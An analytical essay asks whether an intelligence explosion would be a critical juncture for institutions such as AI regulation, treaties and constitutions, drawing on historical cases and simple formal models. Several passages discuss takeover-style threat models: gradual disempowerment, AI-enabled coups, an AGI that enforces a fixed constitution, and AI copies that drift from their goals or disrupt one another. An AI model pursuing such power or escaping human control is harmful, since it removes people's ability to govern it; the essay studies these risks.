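Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

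A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also said that human oversight would not disappear entirely (羅, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, 2026).

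Both statements could be true. If research keeps getting harder, AI can do a growing share of the work and still only keep progress at its old rate. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence about acceleration, because "a major factor" is not a measurement and a company has commercial reasons to advertise such a claim.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) directly measured how well an AI model does one part of research, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, did this for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result matters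 because computing power for experiments is one of the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion. But results on eight tasks are not enough to determine how much faster a whole laboratory improves its models.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a disagreement about the growing use of AI in research. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing tools. By late 2026, AI was clearly helping to build AI, but nobody had shown that this was making progress accelerate. Whether an intelligence explosion would be a critical juncture is therefore still a question about a hypothetical event.

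### Would choices matter more than usual?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions, such as those about autonomous weapons, space resources and the legal rights of AI systems. They illustrate the pace by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Thirty newly independent states would write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

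This is good evidence that haste would change what people decide, but not that the decisions would have lasting effects, since people can reverse a hasty decision a month later. An intelligence explosion would be a critical juncture only if choices made during it affected some institution much more than choices made before or after.

An intelligence explosion would also have to be short compared with its legacy. If it lasted ten years and a treaty from that time lasted sixty, the temporal leverage would be 60/10 = 6, about the same as for the German city ordinances. If it lasted five years and new technology made the treaty useless after another five, the leverage would be 1. The second case is a real possibility, because rapid change might continue after the first rules were adopted.

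The speed of AI progress could be a permissive condition, because laws and agencies that take years to change would no longer fit what they govern. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists a similar danger, that AI progress could become too fast for human oversight and governance to respond. What replaced the old rules would depend instead on productive conditions, including who controlled the best models, what those actors wanted and which proposals were ready.

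A near miss is also possible. Governments might seriously consider an international agency for AI, fail to agree, and return to their existing arrangements, much as they did with a strong global financial regulator after 2008. The technology could then transform the economy while those arrangements stayed the same.

### Regulation, treaties and constitutions

The answer could differ between institutions, as it did for Europe and the United States during the pandemic.

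| Institution | What could open it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | Existing laws do not cover the new systems | New rules may soon be obsolete |
| Treaties and alliances | One country pulls far ahead of the others | Earlier advantages may already decide the outcome |
| National constitutions | An emergency or a seizure of power | Formal amendment is slow, so the text may stay the same |

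AI regulation is the most likely of the three to have a critical juncture. Governments are still deciding who should be in charge of it, as they once were with the telegraph, so there are fewer established rules to displace. The main doubt is whether the first rules would last.

The treaties and alliances that regulate the balance of power between states are institutions, though the balance itself is not. A small lead in AI could upset them if progress accelerated. Suppose two countries follow the path in the table for r = 2, with one a year behind the other. The leader's AI is twice as good as its rival's after the first year and about seven times as good before the end of the third. If AI instead kept doubling once a year, the leader's would stay twice as good.

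That calculation also suggests why leaders' choices might matter less than they seem to. The United States and China have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026). If the country with more computing power was always going to win, the decisive period was when it built or bought its computers.

Constitutions are the hardest of the three to change on purpose. An amendment to the American constitution needs the approval of three quarters of the states, while the five doublings for r = 2 would fit within one presidential term. Drift is more likely than deliberate change. Parliamentary hearings and court appeals could lose much of their force if they took longer than the events they were meant to control, even if the constitution's text stayed the same. A coup during the explosion could change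 a constitution much faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI-controlled armed forces could make coups more likely.

### Faster change and wider differences

Nagar and Eaves are the most confident that AI will be a critical juncture. They compare it with the Black Death, following Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that the plague magnified small differences between eastern and western Europe. The faster AI develops and the more its control is concentrated in a few countries, the more they expect countries' institutions to diverge. If AI improves slowly and spreads widely, they expect governments to have time to adapt and learn from one another.

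They give four reasons for expecting divergence. AI affects many sectors in different ways, and it changes faster than the law. Access is very unequal, and 2.2 billion people still do not use the internet. Governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates sees it as a way to industrialise and appointed the world's first AI minister. Britain, more worried about dangers such as cyberattacks, set up an institute to test AI models.

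Their best example of an older institution shaping the response concerns deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of people. A 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as violations of privacy, because specific laws covered only copyright infringement. China adopted rules against deepfakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly.

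Unequal access to advanced AI differs from the cause in the plague argument, which was a shared shock that magnified earlier differences. If a poor country has no agency for advanced AI only because it has little of the technology, it may set one up as soon as the technology arrives. To show path dependence, researchers would have to find that countries still differed after their access became similar.

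Rapid progress could even make institutions more alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of a race to the bottom, in which countries relax strict safety or environmental regulations to keep up with less careful rivals. Nagar and Eaves's rule therefore seems plausible for countries with unequal access to AI but less so for close competitors.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect neither outcome to come quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous have good reason to be slower still.

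This argument is mainly about adoption, so the rapid progress of AI since 2025 does not refute it. Google's use of AI for most of its production code suggests that adoption can be fast in software companies, but adoption is easier there than in most of the economy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the rest of the economy, AI will spread too slowly for its spread to be a critical juncture. A short political episode during that spread could still be one, as the British reform of 1832 may have been during industrialisation.

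Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that societies have absorbed every past shock of this kind by developing new norms and institutions. One test he proposes is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. He also says that the Black Death did not permanently alter systems of governance, which seems to contradict Nagar and Eaves. The disagreement is partly about wording, since kings and nobles continued to rule after the plague but the rules binding peasants changed a great deal. A shock that societies absorb can also still be a critical juncture, because the new institutions that absorb it can be the juncture's legacy.

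### Would anyone be steering?

Some writers expect people to lose control of their institutions without any decisive moment. In the scenario that Jan Kulveit and colleagues call "gradual disempowerment", AI systems become better than people at one job after another. Firms and governments hand over more work to them, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. If the loss of control became more likely every year whatever anyone chose, the process would end in a tipping point rather than a critical juncture.

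Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says the scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes and protests. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the Swing riots, and American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it harms, which could redirect or reverse the spread of AI.

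Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it may not give those who resist what they want. The Swing riots helped reformers win the 1831 election, but the reform that followed gave nothing to the labourers who had rioted. And Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to keep a revolt in check.

Jedlička's most useful idea for dating a juncture is that the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity". MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think that some opportunities will close early, because people agree more easily to share power before they know who will have it.

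Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and each values a share of the world's future resources by its square root. If the winner takes everything, each country's expected value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the winner has to give the loser 20 per cent, it is

0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67.

Before the race, both countries prefer an agreement to share. Afterwards, the winner gets 1 by keeping everything and only 0.89 by honouring the agreement, so the agreement is useful only if it is binding. In this example, choices matter most before the explosion has produced a winner.

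### American access to models before release

The United States improvised a new arrangement for advanced AI in 2026. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were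 still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework in early November.

The government departed from its usual procedures and had several options, both signs that a juncture may be open. But a later president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress, and the arrangement is too new to have a legacy. Historians might date the juncture to June 2026 if Congress turned the arrangement into a permanent licensing law, or call the episode a near miss if the government dropped it.

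### What the theory predicts about choices

Scholars developed critical juncture theory from past cases, none of which involved an intelligence explosion. Its predictions about one are therefore inferences from other kinds of events, and the American arrangement is only an early and partial test of those predictions.

| Inference | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Existing institutions will shape each country's response | Countries with very different laws and agencies adopt much the same rules |
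| A few people will have most of the influence | Legislatures, courts or voters reverse the main decisions while the period is still open |
| Rules improvised early will outlast their purpose | Governments usually repeal such rules soon after the original problem has passed |
| Designers will misjudge what their rules do | Forecasts that officials wrote down in advance mostly come true |

The American government's first steps fit the expectation that people in a hurry will use the tools they already have. Export controls are meant to regulate what goes abroad, but officials used them to take models off the market. This resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. A country without such controls, or without leading AI companies, could not have responded the same way.

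Influence was also concentrated in June 2026, when the main participants were the president, one department and a few companies. People who can act without a vote have an advantage when events move quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that machine learning researchers can now influence companies by refusing to work for them, but would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs. In transitions to democracy, strikes and long protests often affected what the negotiators could agree, which is a reason for caution here.

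The evidence that improvised rules last is mixed. Brazil's compulsory union tax survived 72 years after Vargas's rule, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant international agreement on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. But such examples are easier to remember than rules that disappeared. Many emergency measures from the pandemic soon ended, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted only 19 days. The access framework is more likely to survive if companies build their release schedules around it, or if established developers come to value it for hindering new competitors.

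The case for expecting misjudgements is stronger. Rulers' mistakes probably contributed to at least two thirds of the transitions to democracy that Treisman studied, and an intelligence explosion would give people less time to learn between decisions. AI advisers might help, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope, but leaders can ignore good advice, as the Polish communists did in 1989. The American order may already be an example of misjudgement, if its drafters meant to avoid licensing. But they may have wanted a licensing system without calling it one, and outsiders cannot easily tell while the government keeps the framework's details secret.

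## Would advanced AI make institutions harder or easier to change?

Advanced AI could weaken or strengthen each factor that keeps an institution in place, from the difficulty of replacing it to the public's belief that it is right.

| Support | How AI could make change easier | How AI could make change harder | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and switching costs | It drafts and rewrites cheaply | Defenders can also draft objections cheaply | Cheaper rewriting of software, not yet of laws |
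| Learning | It explains new rules to the people who need them | Officials forget how to work without the current system | Projection |
| Coordination | It converts between old and new standards, so people can switch at different times | It enforces treaties that no member can leave alone | Old and new software running side by side |
| Expectations | People stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace | Opponents give up if they think enforcement cannot fail | Projection |
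| Power | Small opposition groups organise more easily | Rulers need fewer workers and soldiers | Police surveillance in China |
| Legitimacy | The public distrusts decisions it cannot follow | Rulers design successors who accept the rules | Projection |

### Rewriting software in eleven days

Programmers used to treat the choice of a programming language as close to permanent, because moving a large program to another language could stop all other work on it for a year. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, and its creator, Sumner, thought a small team would need a year to rewrite it. Instead, he supervised many copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude, which moved it to Rust in 11 days (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in the story, but other companies have done similar things.

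GitHub, which hosts software projects, rewrote the program behind its Copilot coding assistant as 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that the company could not have afforded this before AI agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and people reviewed the changes. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, is wary of headlines that credited the result to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use.

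The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly do not. He thought Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. If he is right, a team no longer has to guess which language will still be popular in ten years, because switching later would take little work.

### Why laws are harder to rewrite than code

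Sumner could tell whether the new version worked because Bun already had a set of tests, with a million checks, that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Laws have no such tests. An AI model can rewrite a tax code in plainer words, but judges decide what the new words mean one case at a time, which may take years.

The rewrite was also meant to change almost nothing for Bun's users, and writing the code was most of the cost. Most political reforms are meant to change who gets what, so somebody loses. Suppose a pension reform costs £10 million to draft, translate and negotiate, and £200 million to compensate people who had planned around the old rules. If AI cuts the first cost by 90 per cent, the total falls from £210 million to £201 million, or by about 4 per cent.

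Easier drafting with AI should matter most where the main obstacle is a lack of expertise, such as when a small country negotiates a long treaty or an opposition party has no lawyers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that people already use AI to draft contracts and analyse legal documents. But defenders of the old rules can use the same tools to write amendments, lawsuits and objections. If both sides can produce long documents quickly, a reform may take longer to pass.

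AI could weaken coordination effects more directly. GitHub replaced its program piece by piece, keeping old and new parts working together and releasing new versions throughout. In the same way, a government could accept documents under both old and new rules while software converted between them. This would help with standards and paperwork, where governments can already order everyone to switch. It would not help where the two sets of rules conflict. For example, a country cannot elect its parliament under two electoral systems and then convert the results.

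### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is already some evidence that AI helps a government resist pressure from citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. It identified 28,023 of these contracts as being between security agencies, such as local police, and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

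They found that local police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether it also breaks out in a given area. They calculated how much unrest the weather predicted in each area and quarter, then checked whether the weather had less effect where police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their result was

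unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A + other factors.

Where police had bought an average amount of facial recognition by the previous quarter, an increase of one standard deviation in the unrest that the weather predicts raises actual unrest by 0.92. Where they had bought one standard deviation more than average, the same increase raises unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. When facial recognition and cameras were measured together, the reduction was at least half.

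The basic estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it passes the 5 per cent level with some additional controls. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local governments that like new technology. But the areas did not acquire facial recognition at random, so police who bought more of it may also have used other methods that the study did not measure. The record of unrest comes from news reports, and China controls its press, although Beraja and colleagues argue that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest.

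Beraja and colleagues also found that police contracts helped the industry. Companies that won their first security contract in an area with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost 49 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest thus led to police purchases that improved the technology, which could help prevent further unrest. This sequence is self-reinforcing, but the study does not show that it keeps the government in power, and they say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

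New technology can also help opponents. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media supported protest movements and populist parties. AI could go further by giving small groups the translation, legal and research help that only large parties can now afford. Nobody has compared this advantage with what AI gives the police, who can also draw on public cameras and official records. If AI lets opponents gather a crowd without building the kind of organisation Kadivar credits with making democracies last, they may win concessions that they cannot later defend.

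### If rulers need fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments respond to citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This need gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments invested in education, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped bring about democracy two generations later. Dependence on people also limits what a ruler can order, because soldiers and officials can refuse.

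AI could make states much less dependent on their citizens by doing the citizens' work, generating taxable profits and running the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their taxpayers.

Advanced AI could make strikes much less effective, even if workers keep the right to strike, by reducing the share of government revenue that comes from their taxes. Suppose workers provide 80 per cent of revenue. A strike by half of them would cost the government 40 per cent of its revenue, so it would give in to demands that cost 25 per cent. If AI companies provided 80 per cent and workers only 20, the same strike would cost 10 per cent, and the government would refuse.

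If this happened, the effect on institutions would depend on who wanted to change them, because citizens would find it harder to win new rights and rulers would find it easier to take away existing ones. In Stinchcombe's loop, a democracy (Y) educates its citizens and protects their work, and the state's need for their cooperation (D) helps sustain the democracy. AI could break the link from D back to Y even if no one attacked the constitution.

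Evidence from oil states only partly supports this prediction. Norway has remained democratic with large oil revenues, and Venezuela's parties used oil money to sustain democracy for decades. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still face elections, courts and business owners who want protection from it. Jedlička adds that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument gives a good reason to expect less pressure on rulers, but it can't be used to predict how many democracies would fall as a result.

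### A constitution that AI enforces

The most extreme form of persistence would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years or longer. They do not claim that this is likely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how it might work for a constitution.

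1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the power to do so, for instance by building every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to accept the AGI's rulings in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original and uses it to check that the working copies have kept their goal as they learned.

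MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

The storage step is the easiest to defend. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of damage before the next inspection, independently of the others, and the system restores whatever version most copies share. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged is

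3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. Each extra pair of copies makes an error much less likely, so a rich institution could make accidental loss extremely rare.

Storing an AGI perfectly does not stop it from changing as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often, testing them in simulated crises, and having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and compare their conclusions.

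The argument depends on three main assumptions. The first is that people can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version of this problem would be enough, because the AGI would need only human-level ability and its designers could use slow and costly methods if no competitor threatened them. They admit they cannot rule out every source of drift.

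They also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, which lets it watch for anyone building a rival. They estimate that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. They expect the price to fall a great deal. MacAskill thinks a single country could also do this within its own borders, though its constitution would last only as long as the country could hold off its rivals.

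The third assumption is that the institution would be secure. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need, because one successful attack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised. Making the copies uniform keeps them faithful to the constitution, but it could also give them all the same weakness.

Such a constitution could protect only some things, such as elections, and leave all other laws to the winners. It could also make some new agreements easier to reach, such as one to share the gains from a race to build superintelligence. If both sides could verify that all their military and police AI would obey a treaty, they could believe promises they would reject today. AI would then make such an institution easier to create and much harder to leave.

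### Rulers who do not die

Death has regularly forced even the most secure regimes to change leaders. MacAskill points out that an AI would not age and that new medicine might greatly extend human lives. He imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

It is unclear how much difference longer lives would make by themselves. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing. Stalin's copies would matter more because they would replace the colleagues and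 officers who might remove him than because they would live forever.

Rulers could also choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose designers can choose their preferences, and thinks parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need to watch them. Democracies could have a milder version of this problem. If moral views improve partly because each generation questions its parents, a society that designed its children to agree with it would lose that source of change.

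### Objections to permanent lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not keep values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values change. Software does not age either, but it often stops working well as everything around it changes. He also doubts that one group could suddenly gain a large enough lead to impose its values on the world.

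The institution Finnveden and colleagues describe would be long-lived and would keep comparing its current systems with the originals. Hanson's examples are inconclusive because no company or nation has been able to consult an exact copy of its founders. His doubts about a sudden takeover are a stronger objection to their argument, because without a dominant power, competition would keep forcing institutions to adapt.

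Fixed rules must also be applied to cases their drafters never considered. Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, and people later learn to copy their minds into computers. If every copy can vote, a rich person can win an election by making a million copies. If no copy can vote, citizens who move into a computer lose their say. The stored originals might all agree on an answer, but either answer could change who governs, even with the text and the AGI's goal unchanged. Judges in London transformed Canada's federation in much the same way, without rewriting its constitution.

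Finnveden and colleagues accept that some new cases may have no clear answer. The institution could then choose a cautious option, or prevent such cases by halting technological progress and philosophical debate. Halting them would preserve the original meaning, but it would be an enormous sacrifice that an institution with rivals could not make.

Present AI is also far from reliable enough to enforce a constitution. The Bun rewrite is a small example of AI copies checking one another. For every copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. They caught serious bugs in plausible-looking code. But some copies disrupted one another's work until Sumner changed their instructions, and he relied on the million existing checks to judge whether the result was right. An AGI enforcing a constitution would have to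 work without a supervisor like Sumner and decide questions that have no such checks.

Hanson thinks the greater danger comes from people who try to prevent lock-in. MacAskill's book favours a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, and limits on how dominant any one country can become. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce these measures could also stop people from challenging its own values. For example, an international agency that could shut down every dangerous AI project would already have much of the power needed to make a constitution permanent.

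## Could institutions settle if rapid change never stopped?

Critical juncture theory describes a short open period followed by a long stable one, but the stable period is not guaranteed. Another crisis may arrive before a new regime has built the support and routines that would protect it. Michael Bernhard's *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015) examines countries where one juncture after another failed to produce a lasting regime.

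France after its revolution fits this description.

| Regime | Years | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Republic | 1792–1804 | 12 | Napoleon became emperor |
| First Empire | 1804–1814 | 10 | Military defeat |
| Restored monarchy | 1814–1830 | 16 | Revolution |
| July Monarchy | 1830–1848 | 18 | Revolution |
| Second Republic | 1848–1852 | 4 | A coup by its own president |
| Second Empire | 1852–1870 | 18 | Military defeat |
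| Third Republic | 1870–1940 | 70 | Military defeat |

Each fallen regime left behind people who wanted it back. Monarchists won the election of 1871 but could not agree on which claimant should be king. In January 1875 the assembly approved the key clause of a republican constitution by 353 votes to 352, and the republic lasted until the German invasion of 1940.

The first six regimes lasted 13 years on average. If the risk of collapse had stayed the same, the seventh would have had a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 70 years, and the chance of at least one of the seven lasting that long would have been about 3 per cent. Something had therefore probably changed by the 1870s, though the calculation cannot show what.

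Chronic instability makes the definition of a critical juncture hard to apply. By Collier and Munck's rule, the revolution of 1848 hardly qualifies, because its republic left little behind. Treating the whole period from 1789 to 1870 as a single juncture gives a temporal leverage of 70/81, or about 0.9, which is too low.

### A race between shocks and consolidation

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a new institution would have time to settle. Suppose shocks arrive at random, every S years on average, and an institution needs C years without a shock to consolidate. Its chance of succeeding is then

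P = e^(−C/S).

If it fails, people immediately set up another, so the average wait for a success is S × (e^(C/S) − 1) years.

| Years between shocks | Years to consolidate | Chance of success | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 13 years |
| 2 | 10 | 0.7% | 295 years |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.3 years |

More frequent shocks don't reduce the chance of success if consolidation speeds up as much as change does. But some parts of consolidation may not speed up at all. The next table keeps shocks at one every two years and assumes that everything else becomes ten times faster.

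| Years (out of ten) that cannot be shortened | Years to consolidate | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 61% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 39% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.7% |

AI could help institutions draft rules and train staff faster. Court cases are harder to speed up. A judge with AI help might write a ruling in an hour, but somebody has to break or dispute the rule first, and people have to live with the ruling before anyone knows how well it works. Samuel Huntington proposed that a democracy is consolidated once power has changed hands peacefully twice, which takes at least eight years if elections are held every four. It takes about 18 years to raise voters who have known no other regime.

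Habit might matter less if AI systems did most of the work that the rules govern, because they could adopt a new rule at once. MacAskill's Forethought essay also raises the possibility that people will one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, so that a believer could make their faith unshakeable. That would remove even the slowest parts of consolidation, but the technology does not exist. Unless people or machines deliberately fixed their loyalties, they could also abandon a new rule as quickly as they adopted it.

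Even a consolidated institution may eventually fall. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each later shock. If shocks come every 20 years, it will last 20/0.05 = 400 years on average, but if they come every two years, it will last only 40. That is still much longer than the time between shocks, but shorter than a typical human life.

Frequent shocks also favour institutions that consolidate quickly, whatever their other qualities. With shocks every 20 years, an institution that needs two years to consolidate has a 90 per cent chance of success, about one and a half times that of an institution that needs ten. With shocks every two years, the faster institution's chance falls to 37 per cent, but this is about 55 times the slower one's.

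Russia in 1917 may be an example, although one case cannot prove the pattern. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2015), in *Political Economy in a Changing World*, recount how the Provisional Government came to power in the February Revolution, suffered more military defeats and an attempted army coup, and fell after eight months. The Bolsheviks won only a minority of the vote that November, but they used their control of the Petrograd soviets, the councils of workers and soldiers, to outmanoeuvre more popular rivals and set up a one-party dictatorship without waiting for most Russians to accept their rule.

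### When a formal model reaches a resting point

Acemoglu and colleagues also built a general model of institutions under shocks. Both the groups and the possible institutions are ordered, for instance from left-wing to right-wing. In each period a shock may change what the groups want or how much power they have. A coalition that is strong enough under the current institution can then replace it, and does so if its members expect to gain after considering all later consequences. The model assumes that groups further to the right gain more from a move to the right, and that such a move never shifts power to the left.

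Between shocks, institutions in this model generally move in only one direction. If the number of shocks is limited, society is certain to reach a final institution, but which one depends on the timing and nature of the shocks. For an endless series of shocks, Acemoglu and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium exists, which doesn't establish whether institutions would settle. An equilibrium here is a consistent set of plans for every situation, and under those plans one institution may keep replacing another forever.

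The effect of a shock can also depend on whether institutions settled before it arrived. Suppose a country has reached a sufficiently democratic constitution and no strong coalition wants to return to a less democratic one. A threat to democracy then appears, but it changes only what people would gain, and who would have power, under even more democratic arrangements. Going back is no more attractive than before, so the country stays where it is or becomes more democratic. If the same threat had come earlier, the country might never have reached that constitution.

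This result gives some support to the idea that institutions are safe once they consolidate, but it holds only while what a ruler would gain from autocracy stays the same. If a new technology lets a ruler police the country with far fewer people, that gain changes and the result no longer applies.

### Why fear of later changes can block reform

People may keep an institution they dislike because they fear what a better one would lead to. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a slippery slope. A tsar might prefer sharing power with moderates to repressing them, but still refuse because the moderates could then ally with the Bolsheviks. But a stronger Bolshevik party can make the tsar more willing to give the moderates rights, because the moderates then have more to fear from allying with it.

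An invented example shows how the pace of change affects this decision. A king receives 5 a year under absolute rule, 8 under a limited monarchy and 0 under a republic, and values each year at 0.9 times the year before. Absolute rule for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to him. If he accepts a limited monarchy, each later year brings a chance p that a shock lets his opponents declare a republic, so the reform is worth

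8 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − p)).

With p = 0.05, or one such shock every 20 years, the reform is worth about 55 and he accepts it. With p = 0.5, or one every two years, it is worth about 14.5 and he refuses.

The king refuses the reform because absolute rule protects him from the shocks. If the shocks ended absolute rule just as often, it would be worth only about 9, and he would choose the reform. Rapid change therefore blocks reform only where reform leaves those in power more exposed to shocks than they already are.

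The earlier *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) draws the general lesson that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives people prefer are unstable. This stability differs from the kind that increasing returns produce. Absolute rule can survive without becoming more rewarding or winning anyone's loyalty, as long as the limited monarchy would not last.

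Rapid change can also give reformers a reason to wait. The 2015 article considers a government that could try a new institution of unknown value, such as a deregulated industry. If the government waits, it might learn the value in another way, for example from another country's experience. If it tries the reform, the industry might become powerful enough to prevent a reversal. Suppose the chance of this is 50 per cent, the industry would want to keep the reform even if it failed, and the government values each year at 0.9 times the year before. If the yearly chance of learning the value from elsewhere is 5 per cent, the government acts when the probability-weighted yearly gain is at least 0.8 times the probability-weighted yearly loss. If the yearly chance of learning is 50 per cent, the gain has to be at least 3 times the loss.

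### Would the shocks run out?

MacAskill doubts that rapid change would last forever. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. In the Forethought essay, he argues that society would eventually reach technological maturity, when it has invented all the major technologies. No new invention could then upset the existing order. Progress would slow even before that, as fewer discoveries remained.

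If he is right, technological shocks would be limited in number, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that institutions eventually settle under that condition. Institutions might settle even before maturity. In the simple model, an institution that needs ten years to consolidate has a 29 per cent chance of doing so once shocks come every eight years on average, and a 73 per cent chance once they come every 32.

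One reply is that many shocks have little to do with inventions. French regimes, for example, fell to street revolts, a coup and lost wars. MacAskill expects advanced AI to help leaders predict and prevent such events, and a single dominant power would have no foreign rivals. He adds that several powers could coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. For instance, whoever first settled a star system might be able to hold it for good.

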